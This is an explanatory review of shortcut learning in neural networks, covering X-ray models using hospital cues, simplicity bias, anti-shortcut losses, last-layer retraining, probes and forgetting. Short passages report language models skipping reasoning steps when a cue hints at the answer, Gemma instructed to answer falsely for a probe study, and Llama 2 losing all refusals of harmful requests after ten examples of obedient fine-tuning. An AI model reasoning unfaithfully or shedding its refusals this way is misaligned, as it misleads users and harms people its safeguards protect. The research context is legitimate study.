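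The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Several standard networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle photographs alone.

A network can ignore a redundant feature without making more errors on the training data, so a more revealing experiment used a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time and complex features that were always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.

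These data sets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used such data because its features are easier to define. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be strong because it predicts the label well or because a network can easily extract it. Hermann and colleagues called these properties predictivity and availability, and varied them separately. In their artificial data, the core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. The shortcut did so less often (85% of the time in one set of experiments) but accounted for much more of the input's variation.

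Since neither feature is perfect, the best possible classifier uses both. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, despite its lower accuracy, and one network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear ones were nearly unbiased.

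Size had a similar effect in images. When ResNet-18, a standard network, classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was a better guide to the correct class. The researchers also used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. The network classified birds on the wrong background more accurately when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

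Hermann and colleagues derive how availability and predictivity combine in a simplified nonlinear network. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product of availability and μ, a number that rises with predictivity. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network would rely more on the less predictive shortcut if it were only about 1.24 times as available. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not a reliable estimate of its size, because it uses several approximations and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative.

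A shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its predictiveness in data that nobody designed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose as a shortcut became more predictive. When a data set contained several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned late.

### Reading the hospital in an X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) is the journal version of the study behind the two-hospital example. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

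Even the 0.931 overstates how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital. It scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on its patients, with 0.802 and 0.750, so combining the data had hardly improved this ability. Much of the higher combined score came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

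Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with their equal and unequal training sets. Each of the five sets contained 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The second column below gives the result of the formula for the value of information under log loss.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Value of knowing the hospital | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
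|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.019 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.033 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.019 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.033 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gain at the two familiar hospitals was larger the more that knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia. The lower scores in Indiana are imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. They also don't show whether the networks learned less about lungs, or learned just as much but hospital cues distorted their scores.

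Removing the cues would be difficult. The networks recognised a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates differed between these departments too, at 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images.

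Log loss directly rewards using the hospital as a cue, which is enough to explain why these networks did so. Gradient starvation could only help explain a failure to also learn about lungs.

Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may exist there too. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals, but they warn that a good result on outside data would not prove that a model uses signs of disease.

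More recent X-ray models also use one disease as a cue for another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add single findings to real X-rays of patients without any. In every model they tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for others. Ark+, a large model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised patients' rankings for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may be correct, since radiologists saw an enlarged heart in many images where the generator was supposed to add a different finding. Training on both edited and real images raised the AUC by 3 to 19% on data from the same sources, and by 1 to 11% for five of six findings on data from other sources. It also made the new model underpredict a finding when another was present, probably because each edit added only one.

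### Does the network learn the better feature in the end?

If costly learning is right, a network eventually learns any feature whose remaining value exceeds its learning cost. But if gradient starvation works through the order of learning, a network that learns the shortcut first may never learn such a feature.

The simplicity-bias experiments fit both theories. In the experiment with the 95% cue, the cue determines the label in nine tenths of the examples and leaves the rest at even odds. A complex feature that predicted every label perfectly would lower the average log loss by 0.693 without the cue but by only 0.069 with it. A learner that picked up the feature only if it lowered the loss by more than some threshold between these two values would learn it without the cue and ignore it with the cue, as the networks did.

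A better test gives a network plenty of time and a constant supply of new examples, so that memorising exceptions is no help. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, ran such experiments on strings of bits, using logical functions for both the core feature and a simpler shortcut. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or matched the label more often. The delay was small until the match rate passed a threshold, then grew steeply. Even with a shortcut that was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. This agrees with the formula above, which gives a pull about 25 times weaker than at the start of training but not zero.

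*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a more pessimistic result for nearly perfect shortcuts. In its problem, the label depends on whether two bits differ (the core feature), while a third bit usually matches the label (the shortcut). If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even after seeing about as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut. The theorem covers a limited training run, so the network might still learn the core feature later, and the paper reports preliminary evidence that it does when the rate of exceptions is constant.

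With a fixed training set, the delay can become permanent. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was a core feature that always gave the correct label. Another was a shortcut that matched the label about 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The rest were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about a billionth, but accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was usually wrong. The model had used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong, so those examples no longer pushed it towards the core feature.

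On data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent on log loss approaches the same solution from any starting point, so the order in which the model learns the features does not explain this result. That solution has the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut can contribute the same margin as the core feature with a parameter a tenth as large, so keeping the parameters small means relying more on the shortcut.

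The theorem on gradient starvation does not depend on the order in which features are learned. Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation at the minimum of log loss plus weight decay, and the simplified networks in their proof have only one such minimum. They also explain informally that the feature learned first removes the gradient for the others. This explanation does depend on order, and it may be true of ordinary networks, which can have many minima.

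An experiment that varies only the order could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one group of networks on data without the shortcut until they used the core feature, and another group on data with the shortcut. They would then train both groups for a long time on the same shortcut data, with the same loss and settings. If the training objective alone determines the outcome, both groups should end up using the same features. If the first group keeps the core feature and the second never learns it, then order matters. The evidence would be stronger if the first group also had a lower total of loss and weight decay, because the second group would then be stuck with a solution that is worse by its own training objective.

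There is some limited evidence on both sides. Qiu and colleagues found that networks kept the shortcut in their representations after learning the core feature, so early learning has some lasting effect. The representations can also contain the core feature without it affecting the output much, in which case retraining the last layer helps. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that larger models relied less on shortcuts, and that a model of fixed size relied on them more as the task became harder. We would expect both results if learning the core feature requires a lot of the network's resources, although larger networks might also rely less on shortcuts because they learn the core feature sooner.

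### Losses designed against shortcuts

Log loss always rewards a larger margin, so a network can keep lowering it by becoming more confident in a shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the output. For two classes, the loss on each example becomes

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (c/2) × m²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. If c is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. An example with a margin of 4 now pushes the network towards a smaller margin, with a force of about 0.38. A shortcut that gives some examples large positive margins and others negative ones can't bring them all to 1.6, but a core feature that is always right can.

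The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. Because they used the test data to help choose the settings, these figures show what is possible and are not a fair estimate of performance on new data. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. When it had only colour to go on, it was wrong as often as the ordinary network but much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

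Another task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, in which blond men are again rare. A model given ordinary training classified 94.6% of all images correctly, but only 40.4% of those in the group on which it did worst. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three percentage points. Group DRO, a form of group-robust training that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, reached 87.8% on the worst group. It requires a group label for every training image, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut.

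Puli and colleagues argue instead that spectral decoupling works because it favours equal margins on all examples. They show that it works in their linear problem even though an assumption behind the starvation theory fails there. They also designed other losses that favour equal margins, including marg-log, whose penalty grows more slowly with the size of the output. The table gives the percentage correct in the worst group, averaged over two runs. "Known" means the researchers had group labels for the held-out data they used to choose settings.

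| Method | Blond hair, known | Blond hair, unknown | Waterbirds, known | Waterbirds, unknown | Toxic comments, known | Toxic comments, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

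The two losses that control margins beat ordinary training throughout, and they lose only a few points without group labels, except on hair colour. But on hair colour, spectral decoupling beats ordinary training by about 9 points here, compared with 43 in the earlier experiment, mainly because ordinary training did much better this time. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the step size and weight decay of ordinary training could move its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, which would imitate the new losses. A weak baseline can therefore make a new loss look far more effective than it is.

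Just Train Twice, the other method in the table, trains one network and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. This works if the first network learns the shortcut much earlier than the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that stronger and more common shortcuts are learned first. However, Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which a network learns both features at the same time and methods of this kind can fail completely. The effect of the extra weight can also fade once a large network has fitted every example, as Byrd and Lipton found with class weights.

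### Shortcuts in current language and vision-language models

Shortcuts persist in models that train on far more data. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions for which C was the correct answer 75% of the time. Afterwards, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, up from roughly 30%, while its accuracy fell only slightly. Log loss rewards this behaviour because C was the best guess in training whenever the model was unsure, so the result is evidence of a shortcut but not of gradient starvation.

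A shortcut can also replace reasoning. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on artificial arithmetic problems with written steps skipped steps more often when a number in the problem gave a clue to the solution. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* that examples that encourage shortcuts are hard to detect from the training loss, because they lower it efficiently. The team instead looks for examples whose gradients are concentrated on the words of the answer and do little to improve performance on held-out data. The same difficulty could arise in training a model to refuse harmful requests or in training a reward model, if a surface cue fits most of the examples.

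Models that combine images and text still rely on backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this problem and tests a remedy on models including Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model. These models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

Some remedies don't change the training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input with the shortcut changed, then average the first model's predictions over the versions. The results come close to those of fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut is uninformative. The method requires knowing what the shortcut is, and the best weights for the average depend on the training data, which outsiders may not have.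 *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a way to search vision-language models for unexpected associations without first choosing a task, which could help find shortcuts that nobody suspected.

*MVI-Bench* (2025), a test of vision-language models with misleading images, notes that shortcuts remain hard to remove when the training data give only the correct answer and no reasons for it. A better loss may not solve this problem. If a shortcut and the core feature lead to the same answer on every training example, the labels alone don't show which one the model should use.

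## Information that a model holds but does not use

Zech and colleagues' networks may have done worse in Indiana because they had learned little about infected lungs, or because the hospital cue outweighed what they had learned. Rational inattention favours the first explanation, because when acquiring information takes effort, a learner has no reason to acquire any that it won't use in its answers. Replacing only a network's last layer and checking whether the errors go away is a simple experiment that can help decide between the two.

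### Replacing the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a known shortcut. They then discarded the last layer, which weights the network's features to produce an answer, and froze the rest. They fitted a new last layer on held-out examples in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression, so it can reweight the existing features but cannot create new ones.

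The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model does worst. Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the shortcut. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a bird on the "wrong" background, so a model that used only the background could get 95% right.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
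|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Contradictory sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on hair colour. The new last layer did about as well using group labels for only a small held-out set instead of every training example. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps with typical images.

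Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, so every training image could have been classified from the background alone. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images. On pictures of the same kinds of bird against plain grey, it was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

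They then returned to the images of joined digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new classifier trained on the frozen features recognised the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new classifier's accuracy was no longer high. This pattern fits the average pull towards a better feature, which is small when the digit is right 95% or 99% of the time and zero when it is always right. A small pull was apparently enough for these networks to build the vehicle feature but too little for the last layer to rely on it.

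In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary training gets the last layer wrong by accident. They varied the balance between common and rare groups separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data. On Waterbirds and the toxic comments, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained layer closely tracked that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance (correlation above 0.9). So the original last layer was roughly what the original objective favored, and that objective caused the failure by shaping how the network used its features.

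### What the network had before training

Most of the networks in these experiments had been pretrained on a large general collection of images or text. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured how much this pretraining mattered. They gave a new last layer to a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, and training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to only 92.9%. For a larger network, pretrained on a bigger collection that included many of the same bird species, the same extra training raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3%.

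Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether a bad objective prevents learning, because the networks had already learned the features for birds under a different objective and had little left to learn. It is also weaker evidence against rational inattention than it first appears, because that theory is about information that takes effort to acquire.

The choice of robust training method mattered much less. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, but after the last layers were retrained, the two networks reached 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six data sets, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after retraining. For hair colour, the network trained without weight decay likewise had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. By contrast, randomly initialised networks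 were not competitive on Waterbirds or on satellite images, and networks with higher average accuracy generally had better features for the worst group.

Medical images are a harder case for last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, where most images of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain used to treat the condition. Retraining often failed to improve these networks, perhaps because they already weighted their features well. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that the method can improve results for the worst-performing group in medical data but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. Neither result establishes what Zech's networks had learned about lungs.

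### Features that training weakens

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which they controlled an object's shape, texture and colour, and measured how well a simple classifier could recover each property from a network's upper layers. The classifier could partly recover all three from an untrained network with random parameters. Training such a network to classify one property made that property easier to recover and the other two harder, though the classifier still recovered them at above-chance accuracy.

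When two properties predicted the label equally well, training mainly strengthened the networks' representation of one of them. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily each could be recovered before training. In some layers, the other property became harder to recover than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

One experiment used strings of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute, and the other half carried a hard one that required combining bits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy one matched it only 80% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy one. Classifiers could reliably recover the hard feature from the network only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear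 ones. Yet the value of a single input bit was still recoverable about 80% of the time, so the network had largely kept the bits needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined them.

This network had five layers and only 256 training examples, so the result shows that such losses can happen but gives little evidence of how common they are. But LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned both the shortcut and the core feature, an assumption that lacks theoretical justification.

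Together, the experiments suggest that a shortcut mostly affects whether a model uses a better feature, not whether the model holds it, when pretraining has already supplied that feature or when exceptions to the shortcut still favour learning it. The feature is more likely to be missing from the model when the network starts from scratch, the feature is hard to compute and the shortcut has few or no exceptions.

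### How a probe works

A new last layer is one example of a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activity. To build one for the presence of a chest drain, a researcher runs the frozen network on X-rays with known drain labels and records the activity h at one layer. The researcher then fits

prediction = g(W × h + b)

where W and b are the probe's own parameters and g turns the result into a probability. The last step is to test the probe on other patients' images. If it does well, the activity at that layer contains information about drains in a form that a linear classifier can read.

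A high score can reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks (2019)* proposes giving the probe a second task with arbitrary labels, which it can master only by learning them itself. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is a better guide to the network than the first score alone. The form of the probe matters too. No layer can contain more information about an image than the pixels do, so a sufficiently powerful probe could find the same property in the raw image. A probe therefore mainly measures how accessible a property is.

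A probe's high score does not show that the network uses the property, even when the score reflects information in the network's representation. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* trained some models on tasks that required a particular grammatical property and others on tasks that did not, and probes could predict the property about equally well in both cases. To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing (2020)* removes it from the representation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

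Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then split its internal activity into thousands of features. They ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features only on the probe list and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, with random features still at 1%. Alignment with the probe was therefore a poor but not useless guide to which features affected the answers.

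Intervening on a representation can also wrongly suggest that a model does not use the information in it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six sizes of the Pythia language model at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variables almost perfectly after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but adding the probe's direction to the model's activity had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of size and training stage. These models may not have been using the information, but the result would look the same if the models read the variable along a different direction, or if the early probes had picked up something simple in the wording of the prompts.

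Probes can also miss information. Suppose a layer stores two bits separately, and a probe must detect whether exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, and one trained with logistic regression gives even odds for all four. A small nonlinear probe can classify all four correctly.

Methods that summarise a representation by its largest sources of variation can also understate how much a network uses some features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more (2024)* reports that simple features can account for much more of the variation than complex ones that matter just as much to the computation. *Representation biases (2025)*, which discusses this work, adds that the gap narrows when a network learns the complex feature first. A feature's small share of the variation is therefore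 weak evidence that the network barely uses it.

For language models, the most direct comparison is between the model's answer and what a probe reads from its internal activity. *Causal Tongue-Tie (2026)* makes this comparison within the same run, using questions about which of two things causes the other. It finds that the internal activity can encode the direction of causation when the yes-or-no answer fails to express it. *Inside-Out (2025)* likewise reports strong signs that language models encode more facts than they express.

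### What fine-tuning hides and what it removes

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. *Spectral Unforgetting (2026)* notes that the fine-tuning objective does not reward keeping unrelated capabilities. In 13 of the study's 14 fine-tuning runs, performance collapsed on at least one benchmark. For example, training the small model Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematics. Such a collapse could mean that the model has lost the capability or only that it has stopped using it.

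*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a controlled experiment to test whether a model that stops answering correctly has lost the facts it learned. The researchers trained a language model on facts about 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Next, they briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% early in the retraining and was still 96% at the end. The model must have kept the facts about these people, because it could not have worked out their birthdays, for example, from those of the people in the retraining.

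The same team trained Llama 2 on ten examples that cast it as an obedient assistant, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This result is less conclusive than the birthday experiment, because refusing is simple enough that a model might learn it from scratch from ten examples.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. In their simplified model, the internal representation of each question has a part common to all questions and a part specific to one fact. If α is the share of the common part, training on new facts moves the representation of every old fact at a rate of approximately

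−α × average error signal from the new facts

The model's representations of the old facts all shift together towards the region of the new answers, so the model gives answers from that region even though the differences between the old facts remain. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, a standard rescaling step inside the network makes this shift unhelpful, and training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact continue to accumulate and do lasting damage.

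OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, showed the same sequence. When it learned arbitrary facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered without any practice and then slowly eroded. When it learned which companies made various real products, its recall of old facts did not recover by itself. Removing the strongest direction from each change in the model's weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so the direction that blocked the old facts also helped the model recall the new ones.

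Image classifiers can also hold information in their features that their output layer fails to use. *Heads collapse, features stay (2025)* trained networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying some stored examples from earlier ones. A few examples were enough to keep the old classes distinguishable in the network's features, but the output layer needed far more to classify them correctly. In pretrained networks, the features hardly deteriorated.

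It is harder to say how much commercial-style training erases. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question, so that new correct answers don't offset lost ones. It also corrects for guessing. If a model scores 80% before training and 70% afterwards on questions with four options, the paper's formula attributes right-to-wrong changes on about 2% of the questions to luck.

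Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some of it was clearly masking, in which the model still holds the knowledge but doesn't show it. Models specialised for programming sometimes answered an ordinary question and then carried on into code, and a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate lost knowledge from knowledge that the prompt fails to bring out, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on erasure than to an estimate of it.

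### A test for "not learned" and "not used"

An engineer can combine these methods to diagnose a pneumonia model that fails when the hospital is a misleading clue to the diagnosis. The engineer first gathers X-rays in which pneumonia is equally common at every hospital and splits them into two halves, with no patient in both. The engineer then freezes the model, fits a new last layer on one half and measures worst-group accuracy on the other.

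Interpreting that number requires two reference points. The first is the score of the same network with a new last layer but no training on X-rays. The second is the score of a network trained entirely on balanced X-rays. Suppose, with invented figures, that these scores are 60% and 85%, and that the original model scores 45%. If the new last layer raises the model to 83%, the model had learned to recognise infected lungs but was not using what it had learned. If the result is 61%, training on X-rays added almost nothing that a linear layer can use. Without the first reference point, the engineer could credit the training objective with what the network learned in pretraining, as results on Waterbirds show.

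The engineer should check further before concluding from a low score that the information is missing. Probing earlier layers, using a small nonlinear probe, or briefly fine-tuning the model may reveal it. For fine-tuning, the right comparison depends on the kind of knowledge. The design that Zheng and colleagues used is enough for separate facts, because learning half of them does not teach a model the rest. Pneumonia looks similar in different patients, so training on half the X-rays does teach a model about the other half. The engineer should therefore also fine-tune the network from before X-ray training on the same examples. If the suspect model learns much faster than that earlier network, it probably already held some of the information in another form. If both need equally many examples, it is reasonable to treat the distinction as not learned.

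When a model holds a distinction but does not use it, the fix is to change how its output draws on that information. For a classifier, this means refitting the last layer on balanced data, and for a language model it may mean a better prompt or brief fine-tuning on the neglected skill. The engineer should then change the relevant feature in the input and check that the answers change with it. Further training on the old data could undo the repair, because the old objective still rewards the shortcut.

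If the model never learned the distinction, reweighting its existing features will not supply it, and the model needs new training. The training data must include enough cases in which only the missing distinction leads to the right answer, and the loss must reward getting those cases right. Starting from a better pretrained network may help more than switching to a robust training method, as it did in experiments by Izmailov and colleagues.

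## Labels that do not record the distinctions that matter

A loss can reward a model for telling two cases apart only if the distinction helps predict the label. Labels are usually coarser than the cases they cover. In an X-ray collection, the label "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) covers both patients doctors are already treating and patients nobody has diagnosed, although missing an undiagnosed patient is far more dangerous.

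### Four subtypes under two labels

Suppose a disease has four equally likely subtypes, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and the training labels record only A or B. The subtype carries 2 bits of information, and the label carries 1. A model with no information about a case has an average log loss of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. A model that can distinguish A from B has a loss of 0. The second bit, which separates A1 from A2 and B1 from B2, does not reduce the loss any further.

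Longer training does not help. Suppose a feature equals +1 for A1 and −1 for A2, and the output does not yet depend on it. Each A1 image pushes the feature's weight up, and each A2 image with the same margin pushes it down by the same amount, so the effects cancel at every step. If the A1 images have smaller margins, the effects don't cancel, but then the feature does help to predict the label.

With a separate label for each subtype, the loss starts at ln 4, or 1.386, and telling A from B lowers it only to 0.693. Identifying the subtype within A or B lowers it by another 0.693, to zero.

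### Hidden stratification

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use the term hidden stratification for classes that contain unrecognised subsets on which a model may do badly. They demonstrated it with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They trained a network on only the 20 group labels, then measured its accuracy on each original class. Accuracy on the worst class in a group could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on the whole group. When they instead divided each group's images into five classes at random, the variance between classes was 66% lower on average, so chance explains only part of the spread.

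When a subset was rare or badly labelled, the average accuracy for its group hid most of the drop on that subset. Removing three quarters of the dolphin images from the training set cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but on marine mammals only from 69% to 65%. Giving a quarter of the mountain images random group labels cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%, but on their group only from 87% to 82%.

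A model can do worse on a common abnormality than on a rarer one. On bone X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal images, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is bright and easy to see. The labels were also less reliable for joint disease, because radiologists had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, against 92% of fractures. If an image clearly shows joint disease and nothing else, log loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of about 0.6 that the image is abnormal, so some of the weak performance comes from fitting the labels correctly.

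### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network that reproduced CheXNet and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged half the patients without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without.

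If both groups are ranked against the same patients without the disease, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their shares of the cases. With drains in 60% of cases it would be 0.87, and with drains in 90% it would be 0.92. The same model would look better on a test set with more treated patients. (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share at 80%, which would give 0.91, so their figures may not all come from the same comparison.)

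An ordinary loss can strongly reward a model for detecting the chest tube used to treat a pneumothorax rather than the pneumothorax itself. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,753 of 2,379 patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube, compared with 266 of 2,379 patients without a pneumothorax. Predicting pneumothorax only from whether there is a tube lowers the log loss from 0.693 to 0.475, almost a third.

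Li and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of eight pretrained image models. On the smallest pneumothoraces, the best model detected 96.7% of cases with a tube, but no model did better than guessing on cases without one. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the best result without a tube to 72.0%. The classifiers were trained on images in which tubes and pneumothoraces were correlated, so the features may have contained more information about the lung than the classifiers used.

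The same team also trained models to outline the pneumothorax, which a model cannot do just by spotting the tube. On the smallest pneumothoraces, the best model scored 0.308 for images without a tube and 0.248 for images with one, where 1 is a perfect match. With this more detailed target, a tube in the image no longer helped, but small pneumothoraces remained hard to find.

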